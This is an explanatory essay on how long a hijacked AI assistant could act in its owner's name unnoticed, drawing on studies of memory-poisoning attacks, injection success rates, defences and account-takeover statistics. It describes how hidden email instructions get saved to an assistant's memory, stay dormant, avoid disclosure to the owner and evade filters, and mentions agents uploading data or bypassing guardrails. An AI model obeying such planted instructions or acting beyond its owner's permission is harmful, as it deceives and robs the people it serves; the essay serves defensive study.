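# How long a hijacked AI assistant can act as its owner before anyone notices

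## What counts as a hijack, and when does the clock start and stop?

An AI assistant is a program, running on a large language model, that is meant to act for one person or firm, its owner, through the owner's accounts. It reads and sends the owner's email, keeps their calendar, opens their files and spends their money. A hijack is a lasting change, made by an outsider, that causes the assistant to serve the outsider while it still acts in the owner's name. Dwell time is the time from the start of a compromise to its detection. Nobody has yet measured it across many hijacked assistants, so any estimate has to rely on crimes with a longer record: the takeover of online accounts, the redirection of business payments, and fraud by employees. How well those figures apply to assistants depends on what counts as a hijack and when the clock starts and stops.

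### What the owner hands over

Three large companies offered assistants of this kind to ordinary customers in the autumn of 2026. Paul (2026) reported in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* that Meta's Muse connects to a person's email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine (an emulated computer in the cloud), so it can keep working on requests while the owner does something else. The owner chooses the apps and can revoke access at any time. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* describes a similar product that has its own computer and remembers how the owner likes to work. Google's Gemini draws on emails, calendar, passwords, photos, files and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). In one demonstration it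 phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a service. It can also make purchases through Google Pay, and the owner can set a hard spending cap.

An assistant does most of this out of its owner's sight, as it is meant to. As a result, an unfamiliar message in the sent folder, which would once have been good reason to worry, is normal for someone who uses an assistant.

### Hijacks and their neighbours

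The best-studied way to hijack an assistant is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email, and the assistant follows them as if they came from the owner. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes the weakness to the model receiving its trusted instructions and outside data as one combined input, without a clear boundary between them. One of the centre's test attacks made an agent send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. Another told the agent to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns customers of smaller harms, such as an order they never confirmed or a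 changed delivery address.

Newer models resist the known attacks better, but none has proved immune. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model.

CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for any attack of this sort, including one that ends with a single bad email. Measuring duration requires a narrower definition, in which the compromise has to last, for instance because the assistant has saved the attacker's instruction in its persistent memory, the notes it stores in one session and reads in later ones. An assistant that sends one fraudulent message and then goes back to normal may have done serious damage, but there is no continuing compromise to detect.

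Ordinary mistakes don't count as hijacks because no outsider is involved, but they can look just as bad. Paul reports that Meta employees testing Muse saw it upload sensitive information without permission. In another case, an agent asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private iCloud photos. An owner who has seen a few such mistakes will reasonably take the first sign of a hijack for another one.

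A scam that only imitates the owner is also different from a hijack. The criminal registers an address that resembles the owner's and writes to a supplier from it, without touching the owner's assistant or accounts. A supplier can catch this fraud by looking closely at the address. That check doesn't work against a hijacked assistant, because its messages come from the owner's real address.

When an outsider uses a stolen password to operate the account directly, it is usually called account takeover. The takeover could become a hijack if the outsider also rewrites the assistant's standing instructions, and changing the password might not end it.

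### One case, several durations

Suppose a small firm lets its assistant handle purchasing.

- Day 0: the assistant reads an email containing a hidden instruction and stores it. This is the compromise.
- Day 9: it orders goods on credit from a regular supplier, for delivery to a new address. This is the first harmful act.
- Day 12: the supplier writes to ask whether the firm has moved. This is the first visible sign.
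- Day 15: the owner reads the exchange and understands that the assistant has been working for somebody else. This is detection.
- Day 16: the owner revokes the assistant's access to the firm's accounts. This is containment, the moment the attacker loses access.

Recovery comes later and has no obvious date. The firm has to settle with the supplier, clean out the assistant's memory and check what else it sent in those two weeks.

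How long did the hijack last? The same five dates support at least six answers.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | Containment | 16 |
| Compromise | Detection (dwell time) | 15 |
| First harmful act | Containment | 7 |
| First harmful act | Detection | 6 |
| First visible sign | Detection | 3 |
| Detection | Containment | 1 |

Each of these figures is valid. An insurer adding up losses would care most about the seven days when the assistant was doing harm. Someone judging how alert the owner was would look at the three days between the supplier's question and the owner understanding what had happened. Dwell time is the 15-day figure, following the usage of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins and publishes the best-known statistics on them. It makes sense to include the nine days in which nothing bad happened because the outsider could have acted on any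 of them, and finding the planted instruction on day 5 would have prevented the whole loss.

The clock should stop when the owner understands that the assistant has been hijacked. This is a better end point than anybody's first suspicion because the owner is the one who can cut off access. The supplier had doubts on day 12, so counting any suspicion as detection would make the dwell time 12 days. Between day 15 and day 16, the owner knew about the hijack but the assistant could still place orders.

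Even when a database defines its time measures, the people reporting incidents may not follow the definitions. In *When to Invest in Security*, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) studied a public database of disclosed breaches whose rules count both time to discovery and time to containment from the initial compromise, so containment can never be the shorter of the two. Yet many entries list a shorter time to containment, including one with two years to discovery and one month to containment. Farhang and Grossklags concluded that many respondents had entered the time their organisation spent recovering. Someone who did the same for the purchasing case would record one day, or however long the clean-up took, instead of 16 days. *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022) adds notification as another end point and treats the time to notification separately from the time to identification.

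### Why published medians run short

A median dwell time covers only the cases that somebody found and could date, which are a small and unusual subset. Of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents that Farhang and Grossklags examined, only 150 had an exact time to discovery. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) points out that a breach must be discovered, reported and curated before it enters a database. Uber's October 2016 breach of 57 million records, for example, did not become public until November 2017. Compromises that nobody ever finds are missing from the statistics, though they last the longest.

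Recent cases also bias the data towards short delays, because a hijack that began last month can appear in this month's figures only if someone found it within a month. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate incubation periods during an outbreak, because they learn of an infection only once the patient has symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls this right truncation and warns that ignoring it leads to underestimates of the average delay. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) reports the same bias in raw data on cyber incidents.

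Counting only the hijacks that have been discovered can make them look much shorter than they are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that out of every ten hijacks, owners discover four after 10 days, three after 100 days and three after 400 days. The true median is 100 days and the true mean is 154. Ten hijacks begin on the day a new assistant goes on sale, and ten more begin every 30 days after that. An analyst collects the known cases on day 180, just before the next ten begin. By then 60 hijacks have begun, and owners have discovered all 24 of the 10-day cases, nine of the 100-day cases (those from the three oldest batches) and none of the 400-day cases. The analyst's 33 cases have a median of 10 days and a mean of about 35, because they leave out the 27 hijacks that are still running.

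Corrections exist, but they can't reliably estimate delays longer than those on record. Sangari and Dallal first estimate, from the recorded delays, what share of incidents of a given age should have surfaced by now. Applied to the 33 cases, this step restores the proper balance between the 10-day and 100-day groups and raises the mean to about 49 days. The median stays at 10 because the step gives no weight to any delay longer than the longest in the data. Their full method then fits a smooth curve that extends past that point and uses it to scale up the counts. However, they found that many different curves fit the observed range about equally well while differing substantially in how much they place beyond it. The 33 cases contain no evidence of a 400-day group. Waiting longer would eventually bring that group into the data, but if those three in ten incidents never came to light, the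 median of the discovered cases would remain at 10 days however long the analyst waited.

The bias is worse while an outbreak is growing, because recent infections dominate the data and make the delays look even shorter. Charniga and colleagues note that the bias reverses once the outbreak shrinks. The use of assistants is clearly still growing. Google is rolling out Gemini's new abilities to hundreds of millions of people, so the first published statistics on hijacks will probably be about as biased as such statistics get.

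Start dates can be hard to establish because companies delete their logs. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes intrusions with one stealthy backdoor that lasted 393 days on average, at organisations that normally kept logs for 90 days. Investigators could often no longer tell how the attacker got in. In the purchasing case, suppose the firm keeps the assistant's logs for a week. On day 15 the logs go back only to day 8, and the first suspicious entry is the order on day 9, so an investigator records a dwell time of six days. It would be better to record "at least six days". *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) deals with a similar problem in a set of known attack traces, many of which were given the first day of the records as their creation date because the real date was unknown. It uses the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics for durations that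 are only partly known.

The mix of crimes also affects Mandiant's median. Ransomware gangs work fast and then announce themselves because they want to be paid. SecurityWeek observed that these successful attacks pull the median down, so a lower median is weak evidence of better detection. In 14% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the victim learned of the break-in from the attacker. Someone quietly running another person's assistant has no reason to reveal it, so the overall median of 14 days is a poor guide to how long such a hijack would go unnoticed.

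### Thieves, impostors and insiders

The three measured crimes each resemble a hijacked assistant in some respects. In business email compromise, a criminal uses or imitates a business mailbox to redirect payments, so the crime overlaps with both account takeover and impersonation. Insider fraud is theft or deception by someone with legitimate access, usually an employee.

| | Account thief | Business email compromise | Insider | Hijacked assistant |
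|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Usually a new device or place | The same, or none if the criminal only imitates the address | The usual one | The usual one |
| Knowledge of the routine | Has to read up on it | Has to read up on it | Comes with the job | Already in the mail, files and memory |
| Questions from counterparties | Has to intercept them | Has to intercept them, or receives them at the false address | Often answers them anyway | Often answers them anyway |
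| Life outside the account | Unknown to the owner | Unknown to the owner | A body, a salary, colleagues | None |
| Onset | Abrupt | Abrupt | Often gradual | Abrupt |

The login row is the main reason to distrust account-takeover figures here. Services catch many thieves because an account suddenly appears on an unfamiliar machine in another country, whereas a hijacked assistant connects from the same cloud computer, with the same credentials, as it did the day before. The contrast is weaker than it used to be. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes attackers who skip the login page by harvesting long-lived access tokens, which let software use an account without the password. Still, a thief normally uses a stolen token from somewhere else, which leaves a trace that a hijack does not. Dwell times for stolen accounts therefore probably underestimate those for hijacked assistants, at least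 where the service's own checks ended the theft.

As in business email compromise, the fraud comes to light through a counterparty, meaning anyone the assistant deals with for the owner. A supplier notices a missing payment or queries an address, and how soon that happens depends on the ordinary schedule of business. A thief in the mailbox has to watch for the supplier's query and hide it from the owner. An assistant that handles the mail would receive the query on day 12 as a matter of course and could reply that the firm has moved, in which case nothing would happen on day 15.

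Of the possible comparisons, a dishonest insider has the access most like a hijacked assistant's. A bookkeeper knows which invoices get paid without a second look, and years of the firm's email in effect give an assistant the same information. But a bookkeeper also goes on holiday while someone else opens the post, may spend more than the salary explains, and sits near people who might notice, and none of this applies to an assistant. Remote staff are a closer comparison. Mandiant's insider cases include North Korean IT workers, whose median dwell time was 122 days.

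In some ways, a hijacked assistant is easier to detect than a dishonest employee. An employee may drift into fraud over months, taking gradually larger amounts, whereas a hijacked assistant's behaviour changes abruptly between one session and the next, which software could in principle detect. The assistant can also deal with dozens of counterparties in an afternoon. A hijacker who uses that speed does more damage per day but gives more people a chance to question the transactions. A hijacker who places only one plausible order a month gives up most of that speed and looks to the supplier very much like a bookkeeper committing fraud slowly.

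## How does a hijack outlast the first session?

In the purchasing example, the assistant read a hostile email on day 0 and placed its first fraudulent order on day 9. It would have run many separate sessions in between, and a language model retains nothing from one session to the next. For the hijack to last, the email's instruction has to be stored outside the model, most likely in the assistant's persistent memory. Researchers call planting false or hostile notes there "memory poisoning".

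### From inbox to memory

An assistant's memory is ordinary text in a set of files or a database. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare it to a diary. The model itself doesn't change, and it "remembers" only what the software copies from memory into its input. The software copies some notes into every session and others only when they resemble the current request, so a note about invoices might not reach the model until the owner mentions one.

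The assistant writes many of these notes itself, often without asking, because that makes it more useful. If a supplier emails to say that its accounts department has moved, a good assistant saves the new address. An attacker exploits the same habit. The assistant opens the attacker's message during a routine inbox check and saves the part that seems worth keeping. The note remains even if the owner later deletes the email.

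The note also gains authority once it is stored as a memory. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) points out that software typically places stored memories in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that models learn to trust highly. A filter on incoming mail can't catch the note in a later session, because the note is then loaded from memory.

For the attack to last, the owner also has to miss the assistant saving the hostile note. Owners see the assistant's messages but usually not its individual actions, and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that they don't routinely open its memory files either. Much of the assistant's reading happens in background runs, where a timer starts it and it messages the owner only if something meets a condition the owner has set. An assistant that checks for urgent mail every hour could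 save a hostile note at three in the morning, find nothing urgent and send no message.

### Settings, plug-ins and tokens

An attacker can also make a hijack last by altering the assistant's settings, as researchers at Cisco did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious software package changed the agent's global memory files and a setting tied to each prompt the user submits. The changes survived new projects, new sessions and reboots. Anthropic has since patched that route.

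An owner can also install malicious instructions unknowingly. Many assistants accept plug-ins, often called skills, which anyone can publish. People share configuration files in public repositories, and an owner who copies one adopts every instruction in it.

A thief with a stolen access token can act as the owner without hijacking the assistant. From the outside, this account takeover is easy to confuse with a hijack, but the two need different remedies. Cleaning the assistant's memory doesn't stop a thief who has the token. Revoking the token does, but if the real problem was a poisoned note in memory, the hijack resumes as soon as the owner reconnects the assistant.

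### The chance over many messages

An assistant that reads everything gives attackers a lot of tries. Xu and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Let p be the probability that one exposure to outside content leaves a poisoned note that later sessions can retrieve. The chance of at least one such note after N exposures is

1 − (1 − p)^N

where (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N exposures turn out harmless.

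Suppose, for illustration, that each outside message has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of hijacking the assistant, and that the assistant reads 40 of them a day. The chance of at least one hijack is about 11% after 30 days (1,200 messages) and about 77% after a year (14,600 messages). It passes 50% on day 174.

Xu and colleagues state that this assumes exposures are independent and nobody detects or deletes a poisoned note. Independence is doubtful, since assistants differ in how susceptible they are to these messages. If half of all assistants were immune and the other half had a p of 2 in 10,000, the average risk per message would be unchanged, but only about 47% of assistants would save a poisoned note within a year. The formula also gives the chance that an assistant has ever saved such a note, which is higher than the chance that it still holds one if some notes are deleted. If all notes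 expired after 30 days, the chance of holding one would never exceed 11%.

The larger difficulty is that p is unknown. Laboratory success rates aren't enough to estimate it, because they measure how often a purpose-built attack works once it arrives, and p also depends on how many of the 40 daily messages are attacks. The formula still shows that a small risk per message adds up over a year of reading mail.

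### One email, and what the owner hears about it

The most direct test of the whole sequence is MemGhost, an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for an outsider who can send one email and gets no feedback. They trained a small language model to write such emails by practising on an imitation assistant. They then sent the emails through a working mail server to real assistant software, whose inboxes also held harmless messages. They counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, its visible reply gave no hint of this, and the memory affected its behaviour in a new session.

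The MemGhost attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, running on GPT-5.4 and working in the background. It succeeded in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude software and running on Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw's visible output gave the owner no reason for suspicion in any of the 56 background cases. The attack did less well when the owner had personally asked for the inbox check and received a reply.

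These rates probably overstate the attack's success. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate memories and kept only the 108 that changed OpenClaw's behaviour when inserted directly, and they assumed the email had already got past any spam filter. The attack also took some skill, since none of the five hand-written attacks they tried for comparison ever worked against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6.

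They also simulated a more cautious owner, who added one sentence to the request asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. The table gives the share of cases in which the whole attack succeeded.

| Assistant and model | Background run | Owner asks for an inbox check | Owner also asks for a report of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
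| Claude-based agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude-based agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

For OpenClaw, most of the improvement came from disclosure. With the extra sentence, it still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%, but it nearly always gave the owner some sign of what had happened. Owners could have ended the hijack within minutes if they read the reply carefully, though skimming it would have left them little better off than before. Zhang and colleagues tried the extra sentence only on requests that came from the owner, so it's unclear how much it would help in background runs, where the assistant may not send a message.

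Owners might get a second chance to notice the hijack when the stored text starts to influence the assistant's work, though this seems to depend on the product. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted hostile guidance in the project files that coding agents load at the start of each session. Claude Code named the file in about two thirds of its final messages to the developer. OpenCode, another coding agent, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning trace. Explicit warnings were not a reliable safeguard, because agents that flagged the file as an attack still wrote vulnerable code.

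### False facts are harder to filter than orders

A poisoned note can contain a false fact instead of an instruction. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The assistant saves the new address, and the next time the owner asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. If the false detail were a supplier's bank account, this would be business email compromise with the assistant as the one deceived.

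The GhostWriter attack used emails and calendar invitations to run 16 scenarios against assistants with five memory designs, each paired with four language models. Every assistant started with memories of a simulated working week. On average, the assistants stored about 98% of the poisoned notes and acted on about 60%. Assistants with the least vulnerable design, which treats memories as examples of past work rather than as facts, still acted on 28% to 63%, depending on the model.

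Torres and colleagues wrote each attack in a directive style, which gave orders, and a descriptive style, which stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injected instructions, caught neither style. PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose model to look for them, caught 85% of the directive attacks but only 6% of the descriptive ones. A filter that reads one message at a time probably can't do much better on the descriptive kind, because a supplier that really has changed banks may send much the same email as a thief.

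Gadgil and colleagues, by contrast, struggled in early attempts to make Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, overwrite its own trusted files in response to outside content, so they inserted the hostile text by hand for the rest of their study.

The two results probably differ in part because the tests used different assistants. Most of those in the GhostWriter tests store nearly everything that passes through them, whereas Claude Code and Codex seem to treat their instruction files as privileged. The attacker's skill also matters. Gadgil and colleagues made only initial, exploratory attempts, and in the MemGhost tests the hand-written attacks failed against the stronger models where the trained attacker succeeded. The ease of planting a note therefore varies a great deal between products, and the 98% storage rate doesn't apply to assistants in general.

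### How long a planted note lasts

These experiments measured duration in rounds and sessions, and none ran for weeks. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) exposed web-browsing agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash to a poisoned page, then gave them 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. In one memory design, the oldest text drops out as new text arrives, and ordinary injections disappeared this way. The Zombie Agents attack was still present after every round because the planted text caused the agent to keep renewing it.

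In the second design, the agent searches a database for relevant entries. The attack left about 240 copies of itself there, roughly two and a half times as many as ordinary injections did, so the search returned some of them even for unrelated requests. Torres and colleagues object that this requires an agent to store the same text hundreds of times, and that simply removing duplicates would defeat the attack. The objection seems fair for the database, where the exposure phase lasted 300 rounds, but weaker for the recent-history design, where three rounds were enough.

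Yang and colleagues also found that the attack worked about 77% of the time when the agent stored its raw history, but only 3% to 15% of the time when it rewrote its experience as short reflections or lessons. The rewriting often discarded the planted text as noise. They don't regard this as a defence, because any text that survived could become one of the agent's permanent rules.

A note that stays dormant can probably last longer than one that acts in every round. In the Trojan Hippo attack, a single email plants a note that does nothing until the owner discusses a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The assistant then emails the details to the attacker. Piet and colleagues tested this on a simulated email assistant with four kinds of memory. Without defences, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. Planted notes could still activate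 after 100 harmless sessions. At five sessions a day, the hijack would by then have lasted 20 days without the owner or any counterparty seeing anything odd.

Piet and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the assistant's set-up and a copy to practise on. They also tested each optimised attack on only four new cases. Their result is therefore better evidence that an attack can stay dormant for a long time than of how often this would happen.

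An assistant may leave a planted note in place even if it recognises the note as hostile. In one of Gadgil and colleagues' tests, the planted rule told the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed the rule. In the exchange they reproduce, it identified the rule as a probable injection and offered to delete it if the user agreed. In nine runs out of ten, the rule was still in the file after three sessions.

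Asking the owner before deleting the rule is a reasonable policy, since letting an assistant freely rewrite its own instructions creates other problems. But the hijack stays in place until the owner answers, and a weaker model might take over the work before then. OpenAI's models were quicker to delete the planted rule when it told them to expose the user's private key. That rule survived in none of GPT-5.2's ten runs and in two of GPT-5.5's.

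An early success can also make later ones easier. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of the two Anthropic models, followed the rule about the private key in 60% of first sessions and in all of the later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code from the first session, which already contained the hostile lines and made them look normal. The samples are small, with ten trials per condition, but the pattern is worrying because the model did not become more likely to refuse in later sessions.

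An assistant can behave normally for several sessions and still be hijacked. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 hosted versions of commercial models in October 2026. Each test planted an instruction in one session, ran two harmless sessions, and triggered the instruction in a fourth. The set-up favoured the attacker, because the user's request in the first session was to look up compliance rules and save any the assistant found. Seven versions sent mail to the attacker's address in at least nine out of ten runs, and eleven more did so at least occasionally.

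GPT-5.4 saved the instruction in all 40 runs but never sent the attacker anything. The final request in those runs asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the content and asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs. An owner who had seen only the first 40 runs could reasonably have thought it was safe.

### Which defences worked

Warnings in the prompt did little to stop attacks. Yang and colleagues tried three common ones, including one that marked off outside text and told the assistant to ignore any instructions in it. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Leong added four explicit security rules to the prompts of nine open-weight models. The rules protected none of the models whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce.

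Small filters also did badly. DataSentinel, which inspects each incoming email, missed about 92% of the MemGhost messages. In Leong's tests, a simple classifier and two small language models let the planted document through, but three leading commercial models flagged it when asked to judge it. Better filters may therefore catch more attacks that contain an instruction, but the false change of address is harder to catch.

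Tighter control over what enters memory worked better. AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, scores each candidate note on factors such as who sent it and whether it could redirect communications, then screens notes again when the assistant retrieves them. Its strictest form reduced the average success rate of descriptive attacks to below 12% on three of the four models and to 20% on the smallest, a version of Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, though, and one who did would presumably succeed more often.

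Piet and colleagues did let the attacker adapt, and the four defences they tried still reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. One defence saves nothing from a session in which the assistant has read email. The most restrictive blocks outgoing messages in any session that has included untrusted content, including notes saved from earlier untrusted sessions, and it brought the success rate to zero in every configuration. But it severely limits the assistant, which can't read an email and then answer it unless the owner steps in, and answering email is a large part of the reason for having an assistant.

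Leong's most effective defence was to remove the tool that recalls stored notes, which stopped the attack completely on eight of the nine open-weight models. But in a follow-up on Amazon's hosting service, the attack still succeeded between 32.5% and 97.5% of the time on three other models, which found the original planted document and worked out the instruction again. So if the firm in the purchasing example wiped the assistant's memory on day 16 but left the original email in the inbox, the assistant might read it and be hijacked again.

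Some newer models appear to stop the attack at the first step. GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash never stored the attacker's address in ten runs each. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes stored it, but only as part of a security warning. Newer models aren't always safer, though. GPT-5 sent mail to the attacker in one run out of ten, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

### Outside the laboratory

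Much of the public record consists of demonstrations. Piet and colleagues list several in which security researchers used poisoned memory to extract data from ChatGPT and Gemini, and say such findings tend to surface briefly before the companies patch the flaws. Yang and colleagues cite another from January 2026, in which the security firm Varonis showed that one click on a link could make Microsoft's Copilot leak personal data. These cases show that real products were vulnerable, but they don't measure how long an attack would go unnoticed, because the researchers knew about it from the start.

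In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported real attempts to plant instructions in AI assistants' memory. They described links, often behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI, that opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. Part of the request told the assistant to remember a certain company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The senders were ordinary businesses looking for an advantage, so this is closer to underhand marketing than to theft.

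Any attempt that worked would still count as a hijack. The figures cover only attempts, though, so they don't show how many assistants saved the instruction or how long they kept it. An owner would also have trouble noticing, because a slightly biased recommendation looks much like an unbiased one.

According to Gadgil and colleagues, the security firm Snyk documented a 2026 campaign in which malicious plug-ins, called skills, on the public registry ClawHub altered the files that hold an assistant's personality and memory so that the attacker's changes would persist. Gadgil and colleagues do not say how many owners were affected or for how long.

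In a case of confirmed harm, reported by TechCrunch in June 2026 and cited by Torres and colleagues, hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting them access. The chatbot worked for Meta, not the account holders, and nothing suggests that the hackers changed it permanently, so the lasting compromise was of the Instagram accounts. It is also unclear from the report how long the hackers kept them.

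The incident with the clearest dates involves stolen tokens. Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the software company Salesloft, that businesses place on their websites and connect to their customer records. Google's threat intelligence team reported that thieves used Drift's tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of businesses that used Drift, from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

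Containment came 12 days after the first known theft. Salesloft later disclosed that the intruder had been inside its GitHub account, where the company stored its code, between March and June. Counting from that first break-in, containment took roughly five months. The thieves used the chat agent's keys without having to change its behaviour, so the systems receiving their requests treated them as coming from an application that the customers had already approved.

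## How long do intruders last in other people's accounts?

The Drift thieves kept their access for 12 days by one count and about five months by another, and break-ins in general vary just as widely. Mandiant's median time to detection was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before, but that figure combines ransomware and espionage cases. The median for espionage alone was 122 days, and the backdoor that stayed in place longer than its victims kept their logs went undetected for an average of nearly 400 days.

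Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days mainly to espionage groups and North Korean IT workers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that companies got worse at noticing intruders. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked in 2025, twice their share in 2024. Over the same period, the share of investigations in which victims found the earliest evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52%. Outsiders told them in another 34%. The three-day change is also small compared with the swings in other incident data. IT Brief New Zealand reported one set of quarterly figures in which the share of cases lasting 31 days or more fell from 38% to 23% in a single quarter.

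Mandiant's figures come only from its own cases, which amount to more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks against organisations. Technology companies (17%) and financial firms (14.6%) were targeted most often. The attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw, and some of the longest intrusions were on network equipment that can't run the usual security software. A private person has no such equipment, no security staff and no reason to hire Mandiant. The 14-day figure could be too long or too short for personal accounts, because companies look harder for intruders but also attract intruders who are better at hiding.

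### Stolen personal accounts

The best starting point for personal accounts is *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014), which used Google's records from 2011 to 2014 to study manual hijacking, meaning account takeover by a person rather than a botnet. The study excluded hijackers who knew the victim.

Bursztein and colleagues typed 200 fake logins into phishing pages, one per page. Someone tried to get into 20% of the accounts within 30 minutes, and half within seven hours. Once inside a real account, a thief spent three minutes on average deciding whether it was worth exploiting, often by searching the mail for terms such as "wire transfer" or "bank". If the account looked promising, the thief spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it. The thief then usually wrote to the owner's contacts, claiming to have been mugged abroad and to need a loan urgently.

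Bursztein and colleagues sampled 5,000 accounts that Google returned to their owners after thefts in November 2012. They measured the time from when Google's risk system flagged each account as hijacked to when its owner began the recovery process. They report that 22% of the owners did so within an hour, and half within 13 hours. These figures leave out the time the thief had before the flag and the time the recovery itself took. In the purchasing example, this method would start the count on day 12, when the supplier wrote in, instead of day 0.

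The sample also contains only owners who recovered their accounts. Recovery by text message worked 81% of the time, but falling back on security questions or manual review worked only 14% of the time. People who had given Google no phone number or second email address are mostly missing from the sample, and they probably waited the longest.

Even so, half of these owners acted within 13 hours of the flag, partly because thieves often gave themselves away by changing the password. A thief does this to stop the owner from warning the contacts who are about to receive the mugging story, but the owner then can't log in and may also get a text message about the change. Bursztein and colleagues call the lockout a "double-edged sword" because it slows the owner's response but gives both the owner and Google a very clear signal of the hijacking.

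Thieves adapted to Google's countermeasures. In October 2011, 46% of the takeovers in which the thief changed the password also involved mass deletion of the owner's email, which left the owner without a contact list even after recovery. Google then let owners restore deleted mail, and by November 2012 the figure had fallen to 1.6%. Over the same period, the rate at which thieves changed the account's recovery options fell from 60% to 21%.

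### Leaving the owner in place

Instead of locking the owner out, a thief can share the account and hope the owner doesn't notice. The main difficulty is hiding the replies. If a friend answers the mugging story with "Which hospital are you in?", the owner must not see the question. Some thieves set up a filter that moves such messages to spam or trash. In a sample from November 2012, Bursztein and colleagues found that thieves had set up forwarding rules in 15% of accounts and changed the reply address in 26%. Changing the reply address sends the friend's answer to a mailbox the thief owns, usually under a name that differs from the owner's by a letter or two.

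This last trick complicates measuring duration, because the fraud can continue after containment. Once the thief has moved the conversation to their own mailbox, the friend may still send the money even if the owner changes the password and cleans out the filters.

The 15% and 26% probably understate how common concealment is, because Bursztein and colleagues picked out their hijacked accounts through the owners' recovery claims.

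A hijacked assistant already sees the replies, so it needs none of these tactics. Its owner would therefore not see the failed login that ended many of the takeovers at Google, or the strange filter that might have exposed the others. That makes the 13-hour figure a poor guide to how fast an assistant's owner would react, and the measurement also starts late.

### Newer figures

More recent measurements of personal accounts mostly cover broader crimes or rely on people's memories. Tiits, Kalvet and McBee (2024), in *Identity theft and societal acceptability of electronic identity*, surveyed 2,950 people in five European countries and the United States in the spring of 2022. Of the victims of identity theft, 35% thought the misuse had gone on for a day or less before they discovered it, 23% said between a day and a week, and 15% said between a week and a month. The other 27% either took longer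 or gave no estimate. The median is between a day and a week even if all 27% gave no estimate and are excluded, since the 35% would still be slightly less than half of the remaining victims.

The survey covers misused identity cards and bank accounts as well as email, and respondents had to remember events from up to three years earlier. It also can't count victims who still don't know about the misuse. Tiits and colleagues doubted the 40% who were sure that nobody had tried to phish them, and suspected that many attacks had gone unnoticed.

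These delays would probably be longer for email alone, because the figures include bank and card accounts. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), an official US survey, found that 27% of people whose existing accounts had been misused learned of it when a financial institution contacted them about suspicious activity. Another 21% noticed fraudulent charges. Both kinds of discovery depend on someone checking the money that leaves an account. A mailbox has no monthly statement to check, and a thief who only reads email makes no transactions for a bank to question.

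Hijacked social media accounts seem to return to their owners quickly. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research on Twitter in which 60% of takeovers lasted a single day and 90% lasted fewer than five days. The Twitter researchers looked at tweets, so they measured takeovers that the thief had made public.

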